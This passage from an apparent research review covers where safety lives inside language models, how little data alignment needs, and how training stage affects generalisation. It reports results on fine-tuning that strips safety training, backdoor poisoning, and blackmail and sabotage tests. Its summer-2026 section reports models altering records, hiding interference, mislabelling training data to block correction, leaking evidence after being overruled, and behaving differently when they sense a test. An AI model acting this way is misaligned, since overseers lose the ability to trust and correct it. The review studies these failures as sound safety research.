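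Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, reached a different answer by examining the activity of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's activity into many features, and measured how well each feature predicted whether the model would respond harmfully. In Qwen and Gemma, the strongest signals appeared in the last third of the network in every language. In Llama, the same held for five languages, but in the other three, including English, one of the signals peaked in the middle of the network. Early layers contained almost no signal in any model.

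Both answers can be right because the methods measure different things. Zong and colleagues asked which weights transfer refusal to another model, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar asked where activity predicts the response. If middle layers detect a harmful request, the result remains in the activity passed to later layers, where it may become clearer as the model turns it into words. Predicting the response also favours late layers because the start of the answer is nearly determined by then.

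Methods that look at requests tend to locate safety in earlier layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* compared malicious and normal queries and found that a few adjacent middle layers were crucial for distinguishing them. But the boundaries vary between studies, even for a single model. *Panacea* (2025) compares several studies of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. One found that malicious and normal queries diverged around layers 10 to 20, while another found that disturbing layers 0 to 12 harmed safety most.

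### Training one part of the network

A transplant does not show whether training only one part would be enough. The copied layers were trained to work with changes in the rest of the safer model, which the hybrid lacked. Training only layers 8 to 11 might produce far more than 13 refusals.

Experiments that trained separate parts of a model have produced different answers about which part is best to train. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained only the first or only the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences. The model scored 24.8% on one test of helpfulness with the first layer trained and 8.2% with the last. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also found that early layers mattered most for preference training, and that training a small added layer in a Qwen model worked about as well as full fine-tuning. For SFT, however,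 *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends training the middle 60% of the network. None of these results concerns safety specifically.

The disagreement is less puzzling if many locations work well enough. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness, using a 7-billion-weight model and questions about common misconceptions. An earlier method had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. It chose the heads whose activity best separated true from false answers, then shifted their activity towards the pattern for true answers. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this shift worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones.

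They then replaced the simple shift with a change optimised for each set of heads. Changing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training the model's attention output matrices in every layer. But changing random heads often worked just as well, so the result is weaker evidence of localisation than it would normally seem. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective, although none of the five was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

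The first comparison was misleading because the same statistics determined both which heads to choose and how to change them. A fair test has to find the best change at each location, including randomly chosen locations. Zong and colleagues compared different blocks, but they copied existing weights instead of optimising the change for each block.

This closely matches what Hase and colleagues found for facts. In both cases, successfully changing the behaviour at one location was poor evidence that the model stored it there. The result is encouraging for a developer who only wants an efficient way to train truthfulness, since a tiny update in any of several places may be enough. But it offers little help to an auditor who hopes to check a model's honesty by monitoring one location, because changes elsewhere can also alter the behaviour.

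### Carrying safety across languages

Locating safety can still help researchers make it generalise. Models that refuse harmful requests in English often answer the same requests in languages with less training data. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by using a layer that represents meaning in much the same way across languages.

To find it, they gave models the same queries in several languages and measured how strongly each layer's activity clustered by meaning and by language. They used the silhouette score S, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from others. The chosen layer is the one that maximises this difference:

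S(meaning) − S(language)

In seven Qwen and Llama models, the layer that Yang and colleagues used was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activity at this layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when responding.

The safety training used only English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. ORPO, a preference-training method, had the lowest average success rate of the six standard methods the researchers compared on this test.

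| Language | In the safety training | Original model | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese | Yes | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Korean | Yes | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Thai | No | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Bengali | No | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Swahili | No | 56% | 45% | 13% |

On a second set of harmful requests, LASA again did much better in Swahili but slightly worse than ORPO in Bengali. Across ten languages and both tests, it reduced the average share of attacks that succeeded on a Llama model from 24.7% to 2.8%. General ability stayed about the same or improved slightly.

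The classifier's location mattered. When Yang and colleagues placed it at the last layer of the Llama model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% under a standard method with no classifier. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results suggest why. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared safety features most in the middle layers, although the signals were usually strongest in later layers. The layer that best predicts harmful responses in one language may therefore be a poor choice for carrying safety to another.

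Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that changing safety features can affect which language the model responds in. At one layer of Qwen, they removed features linked to harmless responses in Vietnamese and replaced those linked to harmful responses with their Chinese counterparts. Harmful responses fell by 4 percentage points, but the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points.

LASA localises the information that guides training to the middle layer, but its final stage trains the whole model, so it does not show that training the middle layer alone is enough. The guiding information also depends on capability. Across Qwen models of different sizes, the classifier recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately when the model scored higher on a Swahili general knowledge test, although the gains eventually levelled off.

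Other methods change particular parts of the network directly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. One edits a small set of weights, another transplants layers from a model with better safety training, and another adjusts the attention heads responsible for harmful output in a given language. The reported safety gains came with little loss of general or language ability.

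### From refusal to values

Refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision, because almost any refusal will do once a model has recognised a harmful request. Honesty takes many forms. An honest assistant may have to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis, report that its code failed a test or contradict a user who is wrong. Concern for others varies even more, since it may require bluntness with one person and tact with another.

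Even LASA's yes-or-no classifier had trouble when the relevant facts were implicit. When emoji only hinted at a harmful meaning, 11% of attacks succeeded against LASA, compared with 4% against ORPO. Judging whether a statement is deceptive often requires more inference than interpreting emoji, because it depends on what the model knows and what the listener will conclude.

Honesty could still have a compact mechanism, with a single direction controlling whether the model reports what it believes, even if the relevant knowledge is spread throughout the network. Refusal seems to work somewhat like this, since recognising harm takes broad knowledge but one direction can strongly affect whether the model refuses. Alternatively, honesty may consist of many separate habits, and a change at one location would then improve only some of them.

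The evidence so far does not settle this. Wang and Veitch's experiment is the most relevant, but it tested answers to questions about misconceptions, which may reflect accuracy more than honesty. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) studied preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness by copying activity from a tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights into the untuned version. Copying activity from the middle layers had the strongest effects, and a statistical analysis identified layer 8 of 16 as the most important. But the study used only 80 pairs of responses from one pair of models, and Chaudhury leaves honesty and sycophancy to future work.

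Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace to protect during later training. They also compared the weight changes produced by training on safe answers, harmful answers and mathematics. If safety had its own region, the changes from safe and harmful answers should have overlapped most, since both affect how the model handles dangerous requests. That pair never overlapped most, and sometimes it overlapped least. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced activity in largely the same parts of the model's internal space. This is consistent with the discovery of a refusal direction, because two groups of points can occupy the same space and differ along one direction within it.

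The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise warns that finding components for refusal does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. A convincing test of whether honesty sits in a particular location would change that location, measure the effect across many kinds of task, and compare it with the effect of the best changes at random locations. Neither Chaudhury nor Wang and Veitch did all of this.

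### Cheap to train or easy to damage

If safety depends on a small part of a model, developers may be able to improve safety with little effort and without affecting other abilities. But the transplants by Zong and colleagues show that changing only certain weights can still have unwanted effects. Copying all the MLP weights in the Qwen pair led to 61 justified refusals and 33 unjustified ones. Unjustified refusals were much rarer in the Llama pair, so their frequency may depend on how developers trained the safer model.

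Concentration could also make safety fragile. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small number of critical weights may explain why later fine-tuning weakens safety so easily, and Zong and colleagues propose spreading safety more widely through the network. Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the critical weights during later training, but this helped only when the training was very brief. After fine-tuning on 50 ordinary examples, the model lost as much safety with nearly half its weights frozen as with none frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, in which case locating that mechanism would not be enough to protect safety.

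### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety can also be concentrated in the opening of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the probabilities that models assign to each token before and after safety training. On harmful requests, the probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens. Making a model without safety training begin with a standard refusal phrase made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. This shallow alignment is weak because a response that doesn't open with a refusal may continue harmfully.

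*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the training signal, which raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the model initially gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, so the signal is 0.98. Once the response begins "I cannot help", p might already be 95% for later tokens, and the signal only 0.05. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to start a refusal, and has much less effect on the tokens that follow.

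Changing the training method can extend its effect to later tokens in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training reduced the log-probability of each token in harmful responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. This means the baseline made a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely than before safety training, while training in stages made it about 8,000 times less likely. The model trained in stages was also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of a harmful response. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found large changes throughout responses to harmful requests and only small ones on general tasks.

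Another approach keeps the change near the start of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) replaces the refusal phrase with a short assessment of the request, followed by an explicit decision that controls the rest of the response. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the tokens that a model's refusals rely on most and constrains them during later fine-tuning to preserve safety.

These methods suit refusal because one early decision can determine the whole response. They may be less useful for honesty, since a long answer can begin truthfully and mislead the reader several paragraphs later.

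## Data efficiency: whether a small amount of good data is enough

If safety training mainly changes how a response begins, a small amount of data might be enough for it. Developers have good reason to hope so, because careful examples of difficult judgements are expensive to write. The idea that a small amount of good data can be enough became popular through a 2023 chatbot experiment, which was mostly about helpfulness rather than safety.

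### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens, without RL. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, and the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

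Crowd workers then compared the model with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

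Further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model suggested that the examples had to be good and varied. With 2,000 examples in each case, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale. The varied questions on Stack Exchange also worked better than wikiHow's more uniform ones. Adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

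"Alignment" in this work meant style and helpfulness. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts called for a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the results give no reason to think that 1,000 good examples made the model safe.

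Others nevertheless applied the idea to safety. *ABC Align* (2024) cites the LIMA result as evidence that alignment needs only thousands of examples, and creates fine-tuning data from an organisation's own AI principles. This considerably extends the original claim, because Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a small dataset could make a model follow a set of principles.

### Learning the style before the skill

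The hypothesis also ran into trouble on capabilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose as a power law in the number of examples D, where b is a fitted constant:

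P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 10, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by about 26%, say from 40% to 50%. The law fitted well over the range tested, though it cannot hold indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The pattern was least regular for instruction following, the task closest to ordinary chat.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes into formatting errors and reasoning errors. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore described only part of what the models learned, and the rest took much more data.

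On a test of school mathematics, a Llama model trained on the LIMA dataset answered only 14.7% of questions correctly, while one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems answered 46.5% correctly. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred those of the LIMA-trained model 84% of the time. Such judgements can reward a model for sounding like a good assistant, although GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on the questions requiring several steps.

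The same could happen in alignment training. A model might pick up the tone of a thoughtful, ethical assistant from a hundred examples and still make poor ethical judgements. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test this. Poor ethical judgements would also be harder to detect than wrong answers in mathematics.

### The hypothesis as the length of a program

Part of the disagreement came from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a target score δ:

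C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Suppose a program must answer 90% of school mathematics problems correctly. Without a language model, it would need to include instructions for understanding English, planning a solution and doing the arithmetic, but with a good model it might need only a prompt. The restated hypothesis is that pretraining makes very short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

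Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. They tried prompts, small sets of compressed training examples, and compressed LoRA adapters. Measuring all of these in bits put arguments about small datasets and small weight updates on one scale.

The programs were short. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model's accuracy to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

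This partly answers the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues. A good score on a task can require very little information and an excellent score far more, so accuracy may keep rising with data even if the hypothesis is broadly correct. For safety, though, the difference between good and excellent matters a great deal, because a model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests still answers one in twenty.

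Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they call models "adapted" to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. The definition also leaves out much of what safety requires, because it scores a program on a fixed distribution of inputs. A short program might make a model refuse almost every request of a familiar kind and still fail in unfamiliar situations. The program's length also doesn't indicate whether the behaviour would survive further training.

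### Small safety datasets and their reversal

Small datasets did work in experiments on refusals, at least at first. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions and trained early LLaMA and Falcon models on the mix with LoRA. Most of the safety examples paired a malicious instruction with a refusal generated by GPT-3.5.

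A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers reviewed. Adding only 100 safety examples to its training made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

Adding more of the same data eventually made the model too cautious. With 2,000 safety examples, it was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. A developer who counted only refusals of harmful requests would have missed the overcaution.

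The training also generalised unevenly. Safety examples worded as questions gave less protection against malicious instructions than examples worded as instructions, even when the content was the same. When Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a hateful claim was true, even the model without safety training tended to disagree with it, but models would still write an argument for such a claim when instructed to. Safety data didn't fully correct this inconsistency.

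Small datasets can also remove safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples largely undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safety to a lesser extent. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples for that safety training. Data efficiency therefore helps attackers as well as developers. The small number of documents needed to plant a backdoor also suggests this.

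### Why models revert

Ji and colleagues use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. Their theory predicts that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The stiffer spring, which represents the huge pretraining dataset, stretches less.

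In this account, elasticity has two parts. The first is resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on responses from earlier ones and earlier versions on responses from later ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. But some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions used different text, so the earlier responses may have been easier to predict.

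The second part is rebound, the tendency of a model to revert faster the further alignment training has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The researchers saw the same pattern in models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. If this holds more widely, developers cannot make safety last just by adding more examples of the same kind.

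A newer theory suggests that variety may help where quantity does not. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an aligned response. They then divide the change in this score during SFT into two forces. The driving force comes from the new training data. The rebound force comes from the model's existing behaviour and pushes against the state that earlier training produced. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force at a single token is:

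rebound = −p₊ × Σa² + p₋ × Σu²

p₊ is the probability that the response will be aligned, and p₋ is the probability that it won't. Each a is the probability of one possible next token among aligned responses, and each u is the same for unaligned responses. A sum of squares is large when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

If p₊ is 0.9 and unaligned responses are spread evenly over ten possible tokens, the rebound force is −0.89 when aligned responses always use the same token, but only −0.08 when they are also spread evenly over ten. The theory therefore predicts that a model trained to repeat one stock refusal will lose its safety more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

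Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Llama and Gemma models trained on the more varied sets started out safer. Their safety also declined more slowly in later training, whether that training used unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. This is a reason to be careful about copying the LIMA recipe for safety, since LIMA's responses were deliberately uniform in style.

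A few training steps on harmless data also removed most of the bad behaviour from models with emergent misalignment. But the effects of earlier training did not disappear completely. The researchers trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores were close to the original level, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This would make lost safety easier to restore, but a model that no longer seems misaligned may also become misaligned again quickly.

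Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments show only that the theory is consistent with the results. Their largest models had about 8 billion weights. The theory covers SFT on limited data and may not describe RL or the much longer training of commercial models.

### Teaching Claude Why

Kutasov and colleagues offer the best evidence on what a small alignment dataset should contain. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, so the team first tried training on similar scenarios. Each one gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. The team kept only the responses in which the model did not take the unethical option.

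Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, each showing the correct behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests, reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The three tests offered opportunities for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without being told. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bait, and training on them worked far better.

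| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last dataset was the least like the tests. In its examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude explains the considerations but leaves the choice of threshold to the people responsible for the grid. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct as much as training on test-like scenarios did, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also gave the best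 overall result on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. To create the dataset, Claude wrote a scenario, revised it and drafted a response. It then compared the response with the relevant part of its constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit better. Without the scenario revisions, the misconduct rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting of the responses, it was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

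This result is consistent with LIMA's conclusion that good data can be far more useful than a large amount of mediocre data. But it doesn't show that 3 million tokens are enough to align a model from scratch, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's usual safety training. The extra data filled a gap in that training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in these tests the model used tools and acted on its own.

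The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the better responses worked. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model learned the principles behind good behaviour, but the rewritten responses could have differed in other ways, such as being more cautious. The result held when the team cut the datasets based on test-like scenarios to 8,000 transcripts each, so differences in dataset size are unlikely to explain that part of the findings.

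### Training on documents and persistence through RL

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction, in situations its safety training hadn't covered. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often in the research sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The team therefore tried to change those expectations. They trained base models on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories in which an AI behaves well. They then trained the models briefly on ordinary conversations. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although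 the stories did not focus on blackmail or the other tests.

Training on documents took far more tokens than training on the advice dataset, but the two results are hard to compare. The document experiments started from a base model, which had much more to learn, and they measured different outcomes. Training on documents may also reduce the data needed at a later stage, as Li and colleagues found with model spec midtraining.

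Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they learned more than how to recite it. However, their answers about what Claude thinks differed from their answers about what they themselves think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

To find out whether the improvements would last, the team trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with RL. One had received only general SFT. The other three had also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had received better SFT data as well. The versions with document training kept their advantage throughout RL, and all of them continued to improve.

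This is encouraging for developers, who usually apply RL after such training, but it is a mild test of persistence because the RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, pushing the model in the same direction as the documents. The elasticity experiments trained models in the opposite direction, which is closer to careless fine-tuning by a customer or malicious fine-tuning by an attacker.

Variety helped in RL too. The team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some harmlessness tasks, leaving the user's requests unchanged. The tasks never required the tools, but the model improved faster on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

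Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the methods cannot replace good RL and would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards if the tasks encouraged it. They have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at different model sizes. Their tests also cover a limited set of situations, and they cannot rule out others in which Claude would take harmful action.

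### Failures in summer 2026

Later work did find such situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in simulated workplaces. An auditing model played the users and coworkers, and the researchers ran each scenario 20 times with each model.

The researchers counted how often a model interfered without permission when an AI lab planned an experiment that raised concerns about AI welfare. They also counted how often the model altered records to help a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors.

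They also asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse. The researchers counted how often the models gave the wrong label.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered records | Gave the wrong label |
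|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |

The Claude models always disclosed their interference with the experiment, whereas Gemini hid its own in 11 runs. The Claude models also altered records less often than most other models. They did worst on the labelling task, largely because of the consequences they expected their labels to have. When the warning was reversed, so that transcripts labelled "compliant" would serve as negative examples and training would strengthen refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

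The models could decline to help with training they objected to instead of giving a false label. Claude's constitution permits this, and they usually did it when Lynch and colleagues gave them the option. But Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 17% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 27% of the time. Stricter labelling rules also reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found that a fictional version of Anthropic was about to publish a misleading safety result. It first raised the matter internally, as it should have. After the company's leaders rejected its concerns and its attempt to email outside auditors failed, it gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. Claude's constitution asks for more cautious responses, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

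Unlike models that blackmail to preserve themselves, these models often acted for reasons many people would find sympathetic, but they still deceived or bypassed the people they worked for. One possible explanation is that teaching a model ethical reasoning makes it more willing to act on its own moral judgement. Lynch and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without data on ethical reasoning, so their results cannot confirm this.

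The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers chose scenarios because they produced failures and refined them against particular models. The comparison with other companies' models is unfair because the labelling task involved refusals that Claude models are especially likely to defend. The cases do show that a score of zero on the original tests did not extend to other conflicts between a model's instructions and its values.

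Even the original scores may depend partly on models recognising that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. Anthropic had trained that model directly on test-like scenarios, so the result may not apply to models trained on advice and documents.

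### What "enough" means

The claim that a little data is enough can mean enough for a model to show a behaviour, to generalise it, or to retain it. The evidence is strongest for the first. A thousand examples gave a base model the style of an assistant, and a few hundred taught small models to refuse many harmful requests.

Three million tokens of carefully rewritten advice improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations more than 30 million tokens of correct actions did, which suggests that the amount of data is often the wrong thing to measure. Developers still cannot know in advance how much data is enough, because that depends on how the model behaves in situations nobody has tested yet.

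More data of the same kind may not make a behaviour last longer, and could even speed up its initial reversal. Varied data seems to make behaviour more durable, though the evidence comes from small models. A direct test would be to train one model on ethical reasoning and another on correct actions alone until both behaved equally well, then fine-tune both on the same harmful data. If the first model kept its good behaviour for longer, that would be evidence that teaching reasons makes alignment more durable as well as broader.

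## Training stage and generalisation: whether early or narrow training shapes behaviour elsewhere

A developer with good alignment data still has to decide when to use it and with which training method. In capability training, well-chosen midtraining data makes later RL more effective, and many researchers believe that RL generalises to new tasks better than SFT. If both held for alignment training, a developer could show a model the right documents early, reward good behaviour in a few areas and expect it to behave well elsewhere.

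### How midtraining prepares a model for RL

RL can only strengthen what a model already does at least sometimes. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If RL samples 16 attempts per problem, fewer than 2% of these problems will have a correct solution to reward. If midtraining raises the success rate to one in 20, 56% will.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same RL on mathematics problems to two base models with 3 billion weights. The Qwen model improved substantially, but the Llama model hardly improved and typically gave an empty answer, then repeated itself until it ran out of space. Midtraining Llama on 20 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical web pages made RL much more effective, while a weaker collection of mathematical pages helped only slightly. With about 220 billion tokens of midtraining, Llama models matched Qwen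 models of the same size after RL. The benefit of extra midtraining often didn't show up in tests before RL.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran a smaller experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million weights only on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they had full control over what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and later training covered 11 to 14. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, dividing a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and RL beat using it all for RL by 10.8%. RL carried skills over to a new kind of word problem when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

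The type of midtraining matters too. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on several different correct solutions to each problem improved later RL, including on coding and on reasoning about stories. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) found that SFT-style midtraining lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, while adding RL during midtraining raised it slightly above the starting level. Those scores are from immediately after midtraining, so they don't rule out a later benefit.

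### Documents about aligned AI

The equivalent for alignment would be to make good behaviour likely before the later stages begin. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and took either the aligned or the misaligned action. These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

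The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents describing similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material, so those questions test whether the effect generalises. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

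| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after SFT and DPO. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on added stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one.

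The documents worked almost as well when the researchers added them late. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the end of base-model training led to a misalignment rate of 15% after fine-tuning, compared with 13% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout training. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. However, the average score on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

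These were small models answering two-choice questions, and their later training included no RL with verifiable rewards. OpenAI tried the method under more demanding conditions, starting with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the stories about aligned AI, another on a similar number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

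On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the earlier study, and all three were much better aligned than that study's models. On five of seven chat tests, it made little difference whether the training stories were about aligned or misaligned AI. The model trained on stories about aligned AI did better on a test of blackmail, while the one trained on stories about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On agent tests of scheming and cheating at impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

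Models trained on either set of stories did at least as well on every chat test as models trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whatever the AI in the story chooses. That would also explain the strange result for misaligned stories in the smaller models. RL had a larger effect than either set of documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as RL went on, although RL rewarded only success at reasoning tasks.

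### Model spec midtraining

Examples of good behaviour are often consistent with several motives, so Li and colleagues use midtraining on documents meant to teach the model which motive is the right one.

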